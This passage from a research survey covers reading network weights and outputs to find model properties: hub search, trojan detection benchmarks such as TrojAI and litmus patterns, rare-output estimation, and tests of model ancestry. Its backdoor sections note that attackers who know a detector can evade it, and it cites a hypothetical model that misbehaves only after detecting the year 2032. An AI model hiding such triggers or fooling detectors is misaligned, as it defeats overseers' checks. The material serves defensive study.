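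Output probing is unaffected by ancestry and neuron order, but it needs a way to handle classes that differ between models. ProbeLog, which Kahana and colleagues designed for searching model hubs, describes each output unit on its own by its responses to n fixed images:

φ(f, i) = (f(x₁)[i], f(x₂)[i], …, f(xₙ)[i])

Suppose two classifiers are each given three photographs, showing a dog, a street and a lion. The first classifier's dog output returns 8, 2 and 2, and the second's returns 4, 1 and 1. Subtracting each list's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns both into the same description, (1.41, −0.71, −0.71). If the second classifier also has a lion output that returns 1, 1 and 4, that output's description is (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41). The descriptions of the two dog outputs match regardless of where the outputs are positioned or which other classes each model has.

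The probes are 4,000 random photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. ProbeLog doesn't train them, so it needs no gradients through the models and no labelled model zoo. When it compares two outputs, it uses only the photographs to which the query output responds most strongly. A user can also search by text, such as "dog". CLIP then scores how well the word fits each photograph, and ProbeLog looks for outputs whose responses to the photographs are similar to those scores.

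Kahana and colleagues tested this on two collections. For INet-Hub, they trained 1,500 classifiers on different subsets of ImageNet's classes, using various architectures and base models. For HF-Hub, they downloaded 71 classifiers from Hugging Face. Each score is the share of queries for which the top result recognizes the right concept.

| Query | Collection searched | One description per model | One per output, all photographs | ProbeLog |
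|---|---|---|---|---|
| INet-Hub output | INet-Hub | 0% | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| INet-Hub output | HF-Hub | 13.9% | 14.8% | 26.1% |
| HF-Hub output | INet-Hub | 21.0% | 15.3% | 40.6% |
| Text | INet-Hub | 0% | 16.9% | 43.8% |
| Text | HF-Hub | 17.8% | 22.6% | 34.0% |

A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so even the lower scores show that the descriptions transfer between unrelated models. But when a user searches HF-Hub by text, the first result is wrong about two times out of three, and the right concept is among the top five 53.7% of the time.

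Results on this task depend heavily on what the probe images show. Text search on INet-Hub finds the right concept 1.0% of the time with "dead leaves" images, 43.8% with COCO photographs and 55.4% with ImageNet photographs. Dead leaves had worked as well as learned probes for predicting the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers, though. Overall confidence may be visible on any textured image, but an output for dogs can be recognized only with pictures that resemble dogs to different degrees. The researchers expect COCO to fail on medical concepts for the same reason.

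Running 4,000 photographs through a million models would take 4 billion forward passes, and Kahana and colleagues did not have the resources for this. Instead, they give each model a random selection of the photographs and estimate its missing responses from those of other models. With this approach, testing each model on 4% of 8,000 photographs worked as well as testing every model on the same 15%. Their method, ProbeLog, would need changes to work for generative models, whose outputs don't correspond to named classes.

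### Reading weights across architectures

Kozyra and Bronstein try to make full weight-reading practical for different architectures at once. Their graph has one node for each "interface", a group of positions that must be reordered together. In the two-neuron network, the incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights all follow the order of neurons A and B, so they share one interface. A residual connection adds the outputs of different layers position by position, so one interface can extend through a whole network.

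The Universal Weight Encoder stores features for the individual weights and updates them with operations that respect permutation symmetry. It then summarizes each interface and applies attention to the summaries. The transformer with about 84,000 neuron nodes has 301 interfaces, so attention handles about 90,000 pairs instead of about 7 billion. A compiler derives the graph from the model's program code.

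The researchers tested the encoder on 1,200 small vision transformers with 100 architectures. The task was to predict each model's errors on groups of CIFAR-100 classes, with clean and distorted images. For architectures absent from training, the encoder ranked the models within each architecture with an average Kendall's tau of 0.797, compared with 0.546 for the best earlier method. For architectures larger than any in training, the scores were 0.754 and 0.580. In a smaller version of the encoder, removing the attention between interfaces lowered tau from 0.71 to 0.33. Each score comes from a single training run.

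Each architecture has 12 models, which differ in the amount of training data and the learning rate. An encoder could therefore rank them well by recognizing traces of these two settings. The comparison also leaves out probing, although all the models take the same kind of image and would be easy to run. ProbeGen's published scores are higher than the encoder's on all three older benchmarks, where the encoder scores 98.2% on the MNIST INRs, 85.3% on Fashion-MNIST and a tau of 0.933 on the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

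Kozyra and Bronstein also completed training steps on networks with up to 355 million parameters, using a single 80 GB GPU. Those networks had random weights, so the test measures memory use but doesn't measure prediction. The compiler doesn't yet support rotary position embeddings, which Llama and many other language models use.

### From one family to unrelated models

ProbeX cannot handle a model from a new tree. Its score of 79.9% across all four classifier trees comes from four separate experts, each trained on about 700 labelled models from its own tree. Many trees on Hugging Face have fewer models than that, and an analyst would also need to know what the training models had learned. *W2T* (2026), which predicts training attributes and performance from LoRA weights, has a similar restriction because all its image-model updates come from Stable Diffusion v1.4.

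*Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) reports more encouraging results for reading the weights of unrelated models. The researchers trained a weight-reading model on arbitrary models downloaded from Hugging Face, which differed in architecture and training data. It often outperformed versions trained on laboratory zoos and also worked on models for kinds of data absent from its training. These results are compatible with Horwitz and colleagues' finding that additional trees hurt. That experiment used a linear classifier and at most four trees, and a larger predictor with more varied examples may learn to separate ancestry from other differences.

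Running the models avoids the problem of ancestry if someone has suitable test questions. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) evaluated over 2,000 public fine-tuned models this way. Among fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, they found rarely downloaded ones that raised math performance from 83.2% to 96.0%. Testing every model on every question would take too much compute, so their search method tests all candidates on the same few questions, drops the weakest early and uses the remaining questions on the rest. It finds top models with as few as 50 questions per candidate.

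## Tests with planted faults: hidden triggers and rare behaviour

Fifty questions are enough to find the models in a collection that are best at mathematics, because mathematical skill shows on almost every question. Other properties appear only on rare inputs. A backdoored (or trojaned) model behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then misbehaves in a way that someone planned. Having such a fault is a function-level property, but a random probe will almost never reveal it.

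Suppose one input in a million sets off the behaviour. The probability that at least one of 128 random probes does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹²⁸ ≈ 0.00013

If a hidden trigger appears in one in a million random inputs, an analyst would need about three million random probes for a 95% chance of finding it. Probes can miss a ReLU "hat" for the same reason, because this narrow bump in the network's output can fit between two neighbouring probes. Theoretical results also show that some planted behaviours cannot be found with any feasible number of queries.

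Even so, detectors with only ten probes have done very well on benchmarks. One possible reason is that planting a fault also changes the model's outputs on some inputs without the trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call these "side-effect inputs". If the changes are similar across backdoored models, a detector can learn to recognize them using probes that don't contain the trigger.

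### Ten probes for a hidden trigger

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) used plain probing for this task in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, years before Kahana and colleagues studied the method on other properties. The probes in the 2019 paper were up to ten learned images, called litmus patterns. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels kept the patterns from turning into fine-grained noise.

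For each test, the researchers trained between 1,000 and 2,000 image classifiers, half of them backdoored. The triggers in the test networks did not appear in the networks used to train the detector. The results below are AUCs, where an AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

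| Networks | One noise image | Ten noise images | One litmus pattern | Ten litmus patterns | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Traffic signs, VGG type | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet type | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.92 | – |

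The last column is for the researchers' simplified version of Neural Cleanse, which searches each network for a small patch that changes its predictions. On a traffic-sign network, the search takes about 30 minutes, while the litmus patterns take about 20 milliseconds.

The noise scores on MNIST are good evidence for side effects because random noise almost never contains the trigger. The triggers are black-and-white patterns of 5 × 5 pixels in a corner of the image. Even if a noise pixel counts as a match whenever it falls on the correct side of mid-grey, the chance that any of the four corners matches a given pattern is 4/2²⁵, or about one in eight million. Yet a single noise image distinguishes backdoored networks from clean ones with an AUC of 0.94. On the other datasets, noise does little better than chance, so any side effects there show up only on suitable probes.

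Kolouri and colleagues think the learned patterns work for a different reason. In their view, each pattern becomes a collection of many triggers, so a network that has learned one of them reacts to the pattern. The test triggers were new, but some may have resembled the old ones. The experiments don't separate this explanation from side effects, and both may be right.

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to speech commands, electricity records and film reviews. It also assumed that the analyst has only 2% as much data as the original training set. The analyst uses this data to train 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 with randomly varied faults. These networks are much less accurate than the ones under test. On CIFAR-10, for example, the clean ones have an accuracy of 39%, compared with 61%. The detector consists of ten learned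 probes and a two-layer classifier.

The average AUC over nine combinations of task and fault was 0.97. The lowest score, 0.89, was on film reviews. For that task, the probes enter the network at its embedding layer, so access through an ordinary interface would not be enough. Preparing the MNIST detector took about 14 hours, but checking a network then took 2.6 milliseconds.

The detector needs examples of faulty networks. Xu and colleagues also trained a version on clean networks alone, which flags any network that differs from them. This version did well on some tasks but no better than guessing on two of the nine, so differing from clean networks is a poor sign of a backdoor.

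Both teams found that an attacker who knows the probes and the classifier can evade detection. Xu and colleagues responded by choosing a new random classifier for each check and tuning only the probes. Against attackers who knew the method but not the random numbers, this version had an average AUC of 0.89.

### Finding the fault in the weights

For a weight-reading detector, it doesn't matter how rare the trigger is. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked, one architecture at a time, whether a linear classifier on the weights is enough to detect trojans.

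1. They rescale each weight tensor and, if all the networks started from one pretrained model, subtract that model's weights.
2. They select the 25 tensors that best separate clean from backdoored networks.
3. Within those tensors, they keep the 1,000 individual weights that separate the two groups best on their own.
4. They train a logistic regression, which learns one coefficient per weight.

This simple method had an AUC between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of six recent rounds of a detection competition. It generally needed about 50 training networks per architecture.

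A shared starting point matters here, as it did for Horwitz and colleagues. On image classifiers that started from random weights, the method scored 0.54 for MNIST networks and 0.44 for vision transformers trained on traffic signs. Sorting the values within each tensor, which removes the effect of neuron order, raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.90. On fine-tuned residual networks, whose neurons normally keep their order, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80. But without sorting, the method scored 1.00 and 0.89 on reinforcement learning networks, which also started from random weights.

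### What held up in TrojAI

The competition was part of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. The programme's final report was published in January 2026. In each round, teams received models labelled as clean or backdoored and submitted detectors, which the organizers ran on models the teams had never seen.

Reese and colleagues conclude that two strategies emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Trigger inversion uses gradients to search for an input change that sets off the misbehaviour. This form of input search starts afresh for every model and requires the weights. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew. They found weight analysis fast and effective on small models but much weaker on large ones.

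The AUCs for individual rounds give a more even picture:

| Round | Linear weight classifier | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.86 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
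| 17, malware detection | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18, malware detection | – | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Huster and colleagues used the linear classifier, with the same procedure in every round, while most competitors tailored their methods to each round. Trigger inversion has a large lead only in round 13. The evidence for using it on large models comes mainly from a later round with language models, where two teams using it reached an AUC of 1.00.

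The evidence that size itself makes weight analysis fail is also limited. One team held the dataset and trigger type fixed and found that detection got worse as models grew. The team attributes this to spare capacity in large models, which lets the fault spread over many small changes. But larger models also give the detector more features to choose from, so it needs more training examples. The team acknowledges that this and differences in architecture may have affected the result.

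Reese and colleagues do not claim that language models can be screened reliably. The top four detectors from the language-model round all had perfect scores, so the organizers tested them on twelve more models whose faults activated less reliably. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector fell to roughly chance level. In a question-answering round, a similar change lowered the median detector's score by less than 0.05. The programme did not include models with more than about seven billion parameters.

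### Recognizing the fault or the recipe

The same people trained all of a benchmark's backdoored models with the same software, and planting a fault may leave traces in the weights that have little to do with how the trigger works. A classifier can score well by learning those traces.

Huster and colleagues compared the weights of clean and backdoored image classifiers. The average norms of the two groups overlapped too much to tell them apart, although a backdoored network might be expected to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest given the norm of every tensor still classified 64% of new networks correctly, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no strong justification for why these features work.

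Some evidence suggests that weight classifiers learn more than the quirks of a single benchmark. Huster and colleagues trained their sorted version on networks with one kind of trigger and tested it on networks with another, where it scored between 0.83 and 1.00. But the networks all came from the same laboratory and training procedure, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier works on networks trained differently.

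Another detector uses the sum of each class's weights in the last layer, which has a plausible link to the fault. If a trigger sends images of every class to one target class, the network has to map a much wider range of features to that class than to the others. The target class's weights then tend to have an unusually large sum, which a standard outlier test can detect. This method doesn't need a model zoo, although one helps to set the threshold, and it doesn't apply to every kind of fault.

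Detectors do worse on models that differ from the ones they were trained on. In round 13, the test models differed from the training models in their distribution and their triggers, and the linear classifier fell to 0.52. The organizers also tested detectors from each of the earlier image rounds on models from the others. Many that did well on their own round did poorly on the rest, though one team's detectors carried over better with each round. Reese and colleagues also report that many detectors coped with changes in architecture and source data but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. One would expect this sensitivity if the detectors respond partly to how a model was trained.

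Probing detectors have the same problem, but Xu and colleagues tested theirs with larger differences between the networks used to train the detector (the zoo) and the networks under test. The detector still worked when the zoo networks were trained on far less data than the test networks. When the zoo was built from a different collection of handwritten digits, the AUC on MNIST networks stayed at about 0.99. With substitute photographs for CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for one kind of fault and from 0.95 to 0.94 for the other. On architectures absent from the zoo, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, with only 32 test networks for each architecture. The same researchers still made both the zoo and the test networks.

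Training a detector on one organization's models and testing it on another's would be more informative. Huster and colleagues used two independently built benchmarks but trained new detectors for each, so their good scores on both don't show that a detector trained on one would work on the other.

Trigger inversion has an advantage over a weight classifier, which gives only a probability, because it produces a candidate trigger that the analyst can add to new inputs to see whether the model misbehaves. But a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn similar weaknesses, for instance by associating cows with grass, and that these "natural trojans" caused false alarms.

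### How often a rare output occurs

Sometimes the aim is to estimate how often a model does something, rather than to find out whether someone planted the behaviour. Hilton (2025) notes in *Low probability estimation* that failures too rare to appear in random samples can become much more common when the inputs change. His example is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

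*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways of estimating the probability of a rare output in small transformers. Both run the model and use its internals, but one searches over inputs while the other extrapolates from hidden activations.

The search methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution that favours the rare output and then correct for the bias. Suppose the output occurs on one input in a million, and the search finds a distribution that makes each of those inputs 10,000 times as likely. The output now appears about ten times in 1,000 samples. Each occurrence counts for only 1/10,000, which gives the right estimate:

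(10 × 0.0001)/1,000 = 0.000001

Extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output from ordinary inputs, without having to produce that output. In its simplest form, one measures how far the rare output's score falls short of the winning score on each input, fits a bell curve to these gaps and calculates how much of the curve lies past zero, where the rare output would win. If the average gap is 4.75 and the standard deviation is 1, the estimate is about one in a million. The weakness is that the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, while the data used to fit it lie mostly near the middle. With a standard deviation of 1.1, the estimate is nearly eight times as high.

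Searching did better than extrapolating. For one model, the average error was 6.47 for a constant guess, 3.82 for the better extrapolation method and 2.22 for the better search method. For another, the errors were 6.87, 4.94 and 3.16. Each average covers eight kinds of input, such as English text and computer code. In each of the 16 combinations of these models and inputs, one of the two search methods had the lowest error, but neither was best in all of them.

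However, search has to find at least one input that produces the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, search often finds none and returns an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous mistake in a safety check. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability instead. The paper attributes this to treating components of the activations as independent when they are only uncorrelated, and to extreme values common in language models.

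The paper proposes splitting the rare event into a chain of less rare ones, whose probabilities are easier to estimate. If a tenth of inputs reach the first score level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, the probability of reaching the sixth level is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This method requires a score that rises gradually as inputs approach the behaviour. There may be no such score for a backdoor that does nothing until the whole trigger is present.

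### Estimating averages from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit where Hilton works, wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights more accurately than sampling can. The probability of a behaviour is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so a good method for estimating averages could also help with rare events. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the main attraction is that researchers would not have to wait for even one sample in which the model behaves catastrophically.

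Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain from reading the weights. Suppose a network produces an output only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of about one in a million. The output then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who has worked out this structure from the network can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, using about a million samples per condition, or three million in total.

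One can calculate a single neuron's average output without any samples. Suppose it computes ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), where the two inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The weighted sum then follows the same distribution, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and the average output is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Sampling would need about 340,000 inputs to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.001.

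In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers no longer follow such a simple curve. The preprint *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, handles this for fully connected networks with random weights by calculating approximate descriptions of the activations instead of running inputs through the network. For wide networks, its estimates are more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in experiments.

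These networks are untrained, so they contain no learned behaviour, planted or otherwise. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the next step, following the network through training, will be much harder. That step would require tools that identify the structure training adds to the weights and pass it to the estimator.

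## Recovering training settings and ancestry

Unlike a hidden trigger, a network's training history may not be evident from the function it computes. Two teams could in principle reach the same function with different optimizers or starting models. In practice, different histories usually produce slightly different functions, so researchers have tried to recover a model's history from its answers as well as its weights.

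### Twelve attributes from 100 queries

Oh et al. (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, trained 10,000 MNIST classifiers with randomly chosen settings. They discarded those with less than 98% accuracy and combined some of the others into ensembles, which gave 11,282 models. They trained a predictor on 5,000 of these models and tested it on 1,000 others. It predicts 12 attributes of a model's architecture, optimization and training data from the model's class probabilities for 100 images. One version uses ordinary MNIST images that the classifiers had not trained on. The other learns the images along with the predictor, as plain probing does.

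| Attribute | Chance | Fixed images | Learned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling used | 50.0% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Dropout used | 50.0% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Which part of MNIST it trained on | 14.3% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Activation function | 25.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% |
| Optimizer | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| Batch size | 33.3% | 50.4% | 54.3% |
| Single network or ensemble | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.2% |
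| Average of all 12 | 34.9% | 73.4% | 80.1% |

These accuracies depend on detailed outputs. When the classifiers returned only their most likely digit for the fixed images, the average fell to 39.5%, barely above chance. All the classifiers are at least 98% accurate, so they nearly always predict the same digit. The average was higher, at 54.4%, when they returned only the least likely digit, and it reached 69.7% when they returned a full ranking of the digits without probabilities.

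Oh and colleagues also tested the predictor on models unlike those it was trained on. With learned images, a predictor trained on classifiers with two or three convolutional and two or three fully connected layers kept 81% of its advantage over chance on classifiers with four of each. It kept 70% when the test models' optimizer and batch size were both new. These scores leave out the attributes that differed between training and test. They show that the predictor can still recognize dropout in a deeper network, but it cannot name an optimizer that was not in its training data.

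In a smaller experiment, the researchers used 19 public ImageNet classifiers from five architecture families. With 100 queries, the predictor correctly identified the family of a held-out model 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

### How settings show in the outputs

A setting can affect the function a network learns in several ways. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which may change how a network divides probability among the wrong digits. Networks trained on the same quarter of MNIST learned from the same badly written digits, so they may make similar guesses about new ones. Oh and colleagues did not test these explanations but found that the responses of networks with dropout, with tanh activations or with the RMSprop optimizer formed visible clusters. The predictor also confused two layers with three more often than two with four, so it had learned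 something about depth beyond the quirks of individual models.

Weights should retain more about settings that mainly affect how a network represents its function. The starting weights are a clear case. Take a ReLU neuron without a bias, a · ReLU(wx), and train it by gradient descent with very small steps. Both a² and w² then change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant:

a² − w² = the same value as at the start

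For the equivalent networks 3 · ReLU(2x) and 0.3 · ReLU(20x), the difference is 5 for the first and about −400 for the second. The weights therefore still indicate what kind of starting point each network had, but the outputs don't. Penalizing large weights shrinks the difference towards zero, so the weights may also reveal whether training included such a penalty. The DWSNet's success at predicting the training step of LSTMs suggests that weights are likely to reveal training time too.

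### Settings from the weights

In *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues predicted settings from the weights of about 16,000 convolutional networks trained on five image datasets. For about 3,000 of these networks, which share one architecture with 92,868 weights, they trained classifiers on the flattened weights to predict six settings: the dataset, optimizer, activation function, initialization, batch size and use of data augmentation. Chance accuracy is 20% for the dataset, 33% for the optimizer, 50% for augmentation and 25% for the others. The researchers plot the classifiers' accuracies and call them "fairly high" for every setting except batch size.

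A linear classifier on statistics of each layer did nearly as well for several settings, and its coefficients show which statistics it used. To identify the dataset, it relied most on the filters of the first layer, which respond to edges in the images. To identify the optimizer, it relied on the biases of the convolutional layers. Other parameters may also contain traces of the settings, since removing the biases and normalization parameters made little difference to the larger classifiers in a preliminary experiment.

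The other 13,000 networks have varied architectures. A classifier given only 5,000 consecutive weights from one of these networks, about 5% of a typical network, still predicted many settings well. Initialization was the easiest to detect, followed by the activation function and the optimizer, and the dataset was generally harder. That fits the argument about starting weights, but initialization may also have been easy to detect because the four schemes were very different. One set all weights to 0.1, and another drew them with a standard deviation of 1. The other two adapt to the size of the layer and give a standard deviation of about 0.1 for a layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs.

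Eilertsen and colleagues drew the test networks from the same range of settings as the training networks and, unlike Oh and colleagues, did not test extrapolation to settings outside that range.

The two experiments also use different networks, and even their similar questions differ in difficulty. Oh and colleagues ask which part of MNIST a network learned from, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues ask whether it learned from digits, clothing, house numbers or one of two sets of photographs. An analyst with access to outputs could probably answer the second question by showing the network a few pictures of each kind. Batch size was hard to recover in both experiments, but they cannot establish which approach recovers settings better.

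Recovering the training data from weights also gets harder with more candidates. *MLDS* (2021), which describes the recurrent networks of MLC@Home, reports that a small neural network identified with 99% to 100% accuracy which of five machines another network had learned to imitate. Accuracy fell to 46% with 100 candidates.

### Ancestry from the order of neurons

A model's ancestry is often easier to establish than the optimizer used to train it, because fine-tuning starts from another model's exact weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the arbitrary order of neurons as evidence of ancestry, although this order is an obstacle for most weight-reading methods.

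Random starting weights make every order of the neurons in a hidden layer equally likely. Standard optimizers treat all neurons alike, so reordering the neurons before training would only reorder them in the trained network. Two independently trained models may learn the same features, but neuron 17 in one is no more likely to resemble neuron 17 in the other than any other neuron in that layer. A fine-tuned model's neuron 17 normally does resemble the original model's, because fine-tuning doesn't reorder the neurons.

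The test works as follows.

1. In each layer, it compares the incoming weights of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other and finds the best one-to-one matching.
2. It calculates the rank correlation between the positions of the matched neurons, r = 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of neurons and d the difference in position within each pair.
3. It converts the correlation into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were independent, and combines the p-values of all layers.

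With four neurons, a perfect match gives r = 1, and swapping the middle two gives r = 0.8. Four neurons have 24 possible orders, so two independent models have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly. With ten neurons, the chance is about 1 in 3.6 million, and language models have thousands of neurons per layer.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. The test detected all 69 pairs in which one model descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor. For several descendants of Llama 2, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of these, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on.

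The researchers also applied the test to Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, and confirmed that it derives from Llama 2-70B. Llama 3.1-70B, which has the same architecture, gave a nonsignificant p-value of 0.57.

The test checks only whether two models started from independent random weights. A model that learned by imitating another's answers would count as independent, even if its developer had no permission to use those answers. A small p-value doesn't show which model came first. Two developers who happened to use the same starting weights would also get a small p-value, although neither had copied a trained model. False positives can arise if training treats neurons differently according to their position, for instance by giving each its own learning rate.

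### Disguised copies

Someone can hide a copy from the exact test by shuffling its neurons, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test. It relies on the two weight matrices that feed each hidden neuron in Llama's layers. They run both models on the same text and match neurons between the models twice, once using each matrix's outputs. If one model is a shuffled copy of the other, the two matchings should agree. Because this test needs hidden activations as well as the weights, it is closer to hidden-activation probing than to weight-reading.

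It also gives up the guarantee against false positives. If two independent models learned very similar neurons, both matchings might pair those neurons, and the test would wrongly report that the models are related. Across the 141 unrelated pairs, however, its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. The researchers also trained two models on the same data, in different orders and from different starting weights. The second test gave 0.81 after 100 million tokens, then 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 after 18 billion. Four results are too few to establish a trend, but it would be worth training further to see whether the values stay low.

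The second test can also locate the parts that two models share. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B the smaller Llama 3.2 models derive from, and it still detected a fine-tune of Llama 2 after the researchers retrained one of its layers from scratch.

### Recovering a family tree

A test of independence shows only whether models are related. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) try to reconstruct which models descend from which. Their method, MoTHer, relies on two regularities in the weights.

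The distance between two models' weights grows with the number of fine-tuning steps between them. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, MoTHer instead uses the rank of the difference between their weights. With rank-8 LoRA updates, this rank is at most 8 between a parent and its child but can reach 16 between two children of the same parent.

The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so MoTHer uses kurtosis to tell parent from child. Kurtosis is high when a few weights are much larger or smaller than the rest. Horwitz and colleagues found that it almost always rises during general pre-training and falls during specialized fine-tuning.

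Suppose models A, B and C have kurtosis 9, 7 and 6. The distance is 1 between A and B, 1.2 between B and C, and 1.8 between A and C. The shortest links are A–B and B–C. If all three models are specialized, an arrow from lower to higher kurtosis adds a penalty, so the best tree is A → B → C. For larger collections, a standard algorithm finds the tree with the lowest total of distances and penalties.

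The researchers tested MoTHer on more than 500 vision models and counted a link as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy was 100% for LoRA models of varying rank, 96% for LoRA models of equal rank and 94% for full fine-tuning. For a mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning, the paper reports 83% in its table and 90% in its text. Random guessing would be about 5% accurate. Among five public versions of Stable Diffusion, MoTHer got one link wrong, identifying version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling.

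MoTHer requires the analyst to know how many separate trees there are and whether each model underwent general or specialized training. A mistake about the kind of training can reverse the arrows between parent and child models. For example, the Stable Diffusion versions had to count as general training even though each continued from an earlier one.

The algorithm creates false links because it must connect every model in a group. If an analyst assumes too few trees, it puts unrelated models in the same tree. If the true parent is missing from the collection, the algorithm must attach the children to each other or to some other relative. Shuffling a copy's neurons would also make it look distant from its parent. The method does not yet handle models merged from two parents.

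### Ancestry from the order of training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, designed a test for a developer who suspects that a company's model derives from theirs but can access it only through an interface, without its weights. Language models tend to memorize recent training texts better than earlier ones, and traces of that order survive fine-tuning. To detect these traces, the developer measures the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to texts from the original training data, then correlates them with the order in which the original model was trained on those texts.

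If the developer shuffled the data at random, a model with no connection to that training run would favour the later texts only by chance, even if it learned from the same texts in another order. The random data order therefore plays the same role as the random neuron order in the weight test, and both tests give exact p-values.

The correlation is usually small, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries. The strength of the evidence grows roughly with the correlation times the square root of the number of texts. At a correlation of 0.02, 1,000 texts give a p-value of about 0.26, and 100,000 texts give about 10⁻¹⁰.

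The paper is inconsistent about how many queries the experiments used. The main text gives 100,000 tokens for models based on Pythia and 5 million for those based on OLMo, two families with public training data. The appendix gives 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens (6.4 million tokens) for Pythia and 1 to 5 million sequences (64 to 320 million tokens) for OLMo. The appendix's figure is more plausible for Pythia, because the p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁴ for the largest Pythia model would require a correlation of around 0.65 with 100,000 tokens but only 0.09 with 100,000 sequences.

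Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned models and obtained p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The clearest failures were two of the smallest Pythia models, with 1.4 billion parameters, for which the test found no sign of a relationship (p-values of 0.64 and 0.33). The researchers note that the fine-tuned models with the weakest results had also become much worse at predicting the original training text, which suggests that evading the test this way makes a model worse.

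The test requires the training texts and their order. Many developers keep these secret, but a developer can run the test privately or disclose only part of the data. The test works best with token probabilities, though the researchers still obtained low p-values when they estimated each probability from a single sampled answer. Comparing the suspect model with one known to be independent reduces the number of queries about tenfold. The best model for this comparison is one trained on nearly the same data in a different order, which few developers have.

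The evidence is much weaker when an investigator cannot query the suspect model and has only text it has produced. Counting phrases shared with the training data gave a median p-value of 0.025 from 1.28 million tokens of text from an unmodified Pythia model. Another method, which retrains copies of the original model on reshuffled data, needed only a few hundred tokens, but most of those experiments used models with 3 million parameters.

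### False alarms from similar behaviour

Comparing two models' answers directly is simpler than either exact test, but similar training data can make unrelated models look related. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, than to those of CodeLlama, which is derived from Llama 2. Kuditipudi and colleagues likewise found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

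The data-order test avoids this error only if the training data was shuffled randomly. If a developer saved encyclopedia articles for the end of training and other models also find such articles easy to predict, unrelated models would seem to remember the later texts better. The test also detects a shared data order, not shared starting weights. Pythia models of different sizes all show strong correlations with the same order, although the larger ones are not fine-tunes of the smaller ones. A small p-value is therefore evidence that a suspect model was trained on data in a particular order, which several models may share. The weight test would classify two such models as independent if they had started from different random weights.

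This sensitivity to data order can also expose errors in documentation. The widely used model pythia-2.8b-deduped is labeled as trained on data without duplicates. Testing the model against the order of that data gives a p-value of 0.91, but testing it against the order of the data with duplicates gives about 10⁻⁶⁰, so the label is probably wrong.

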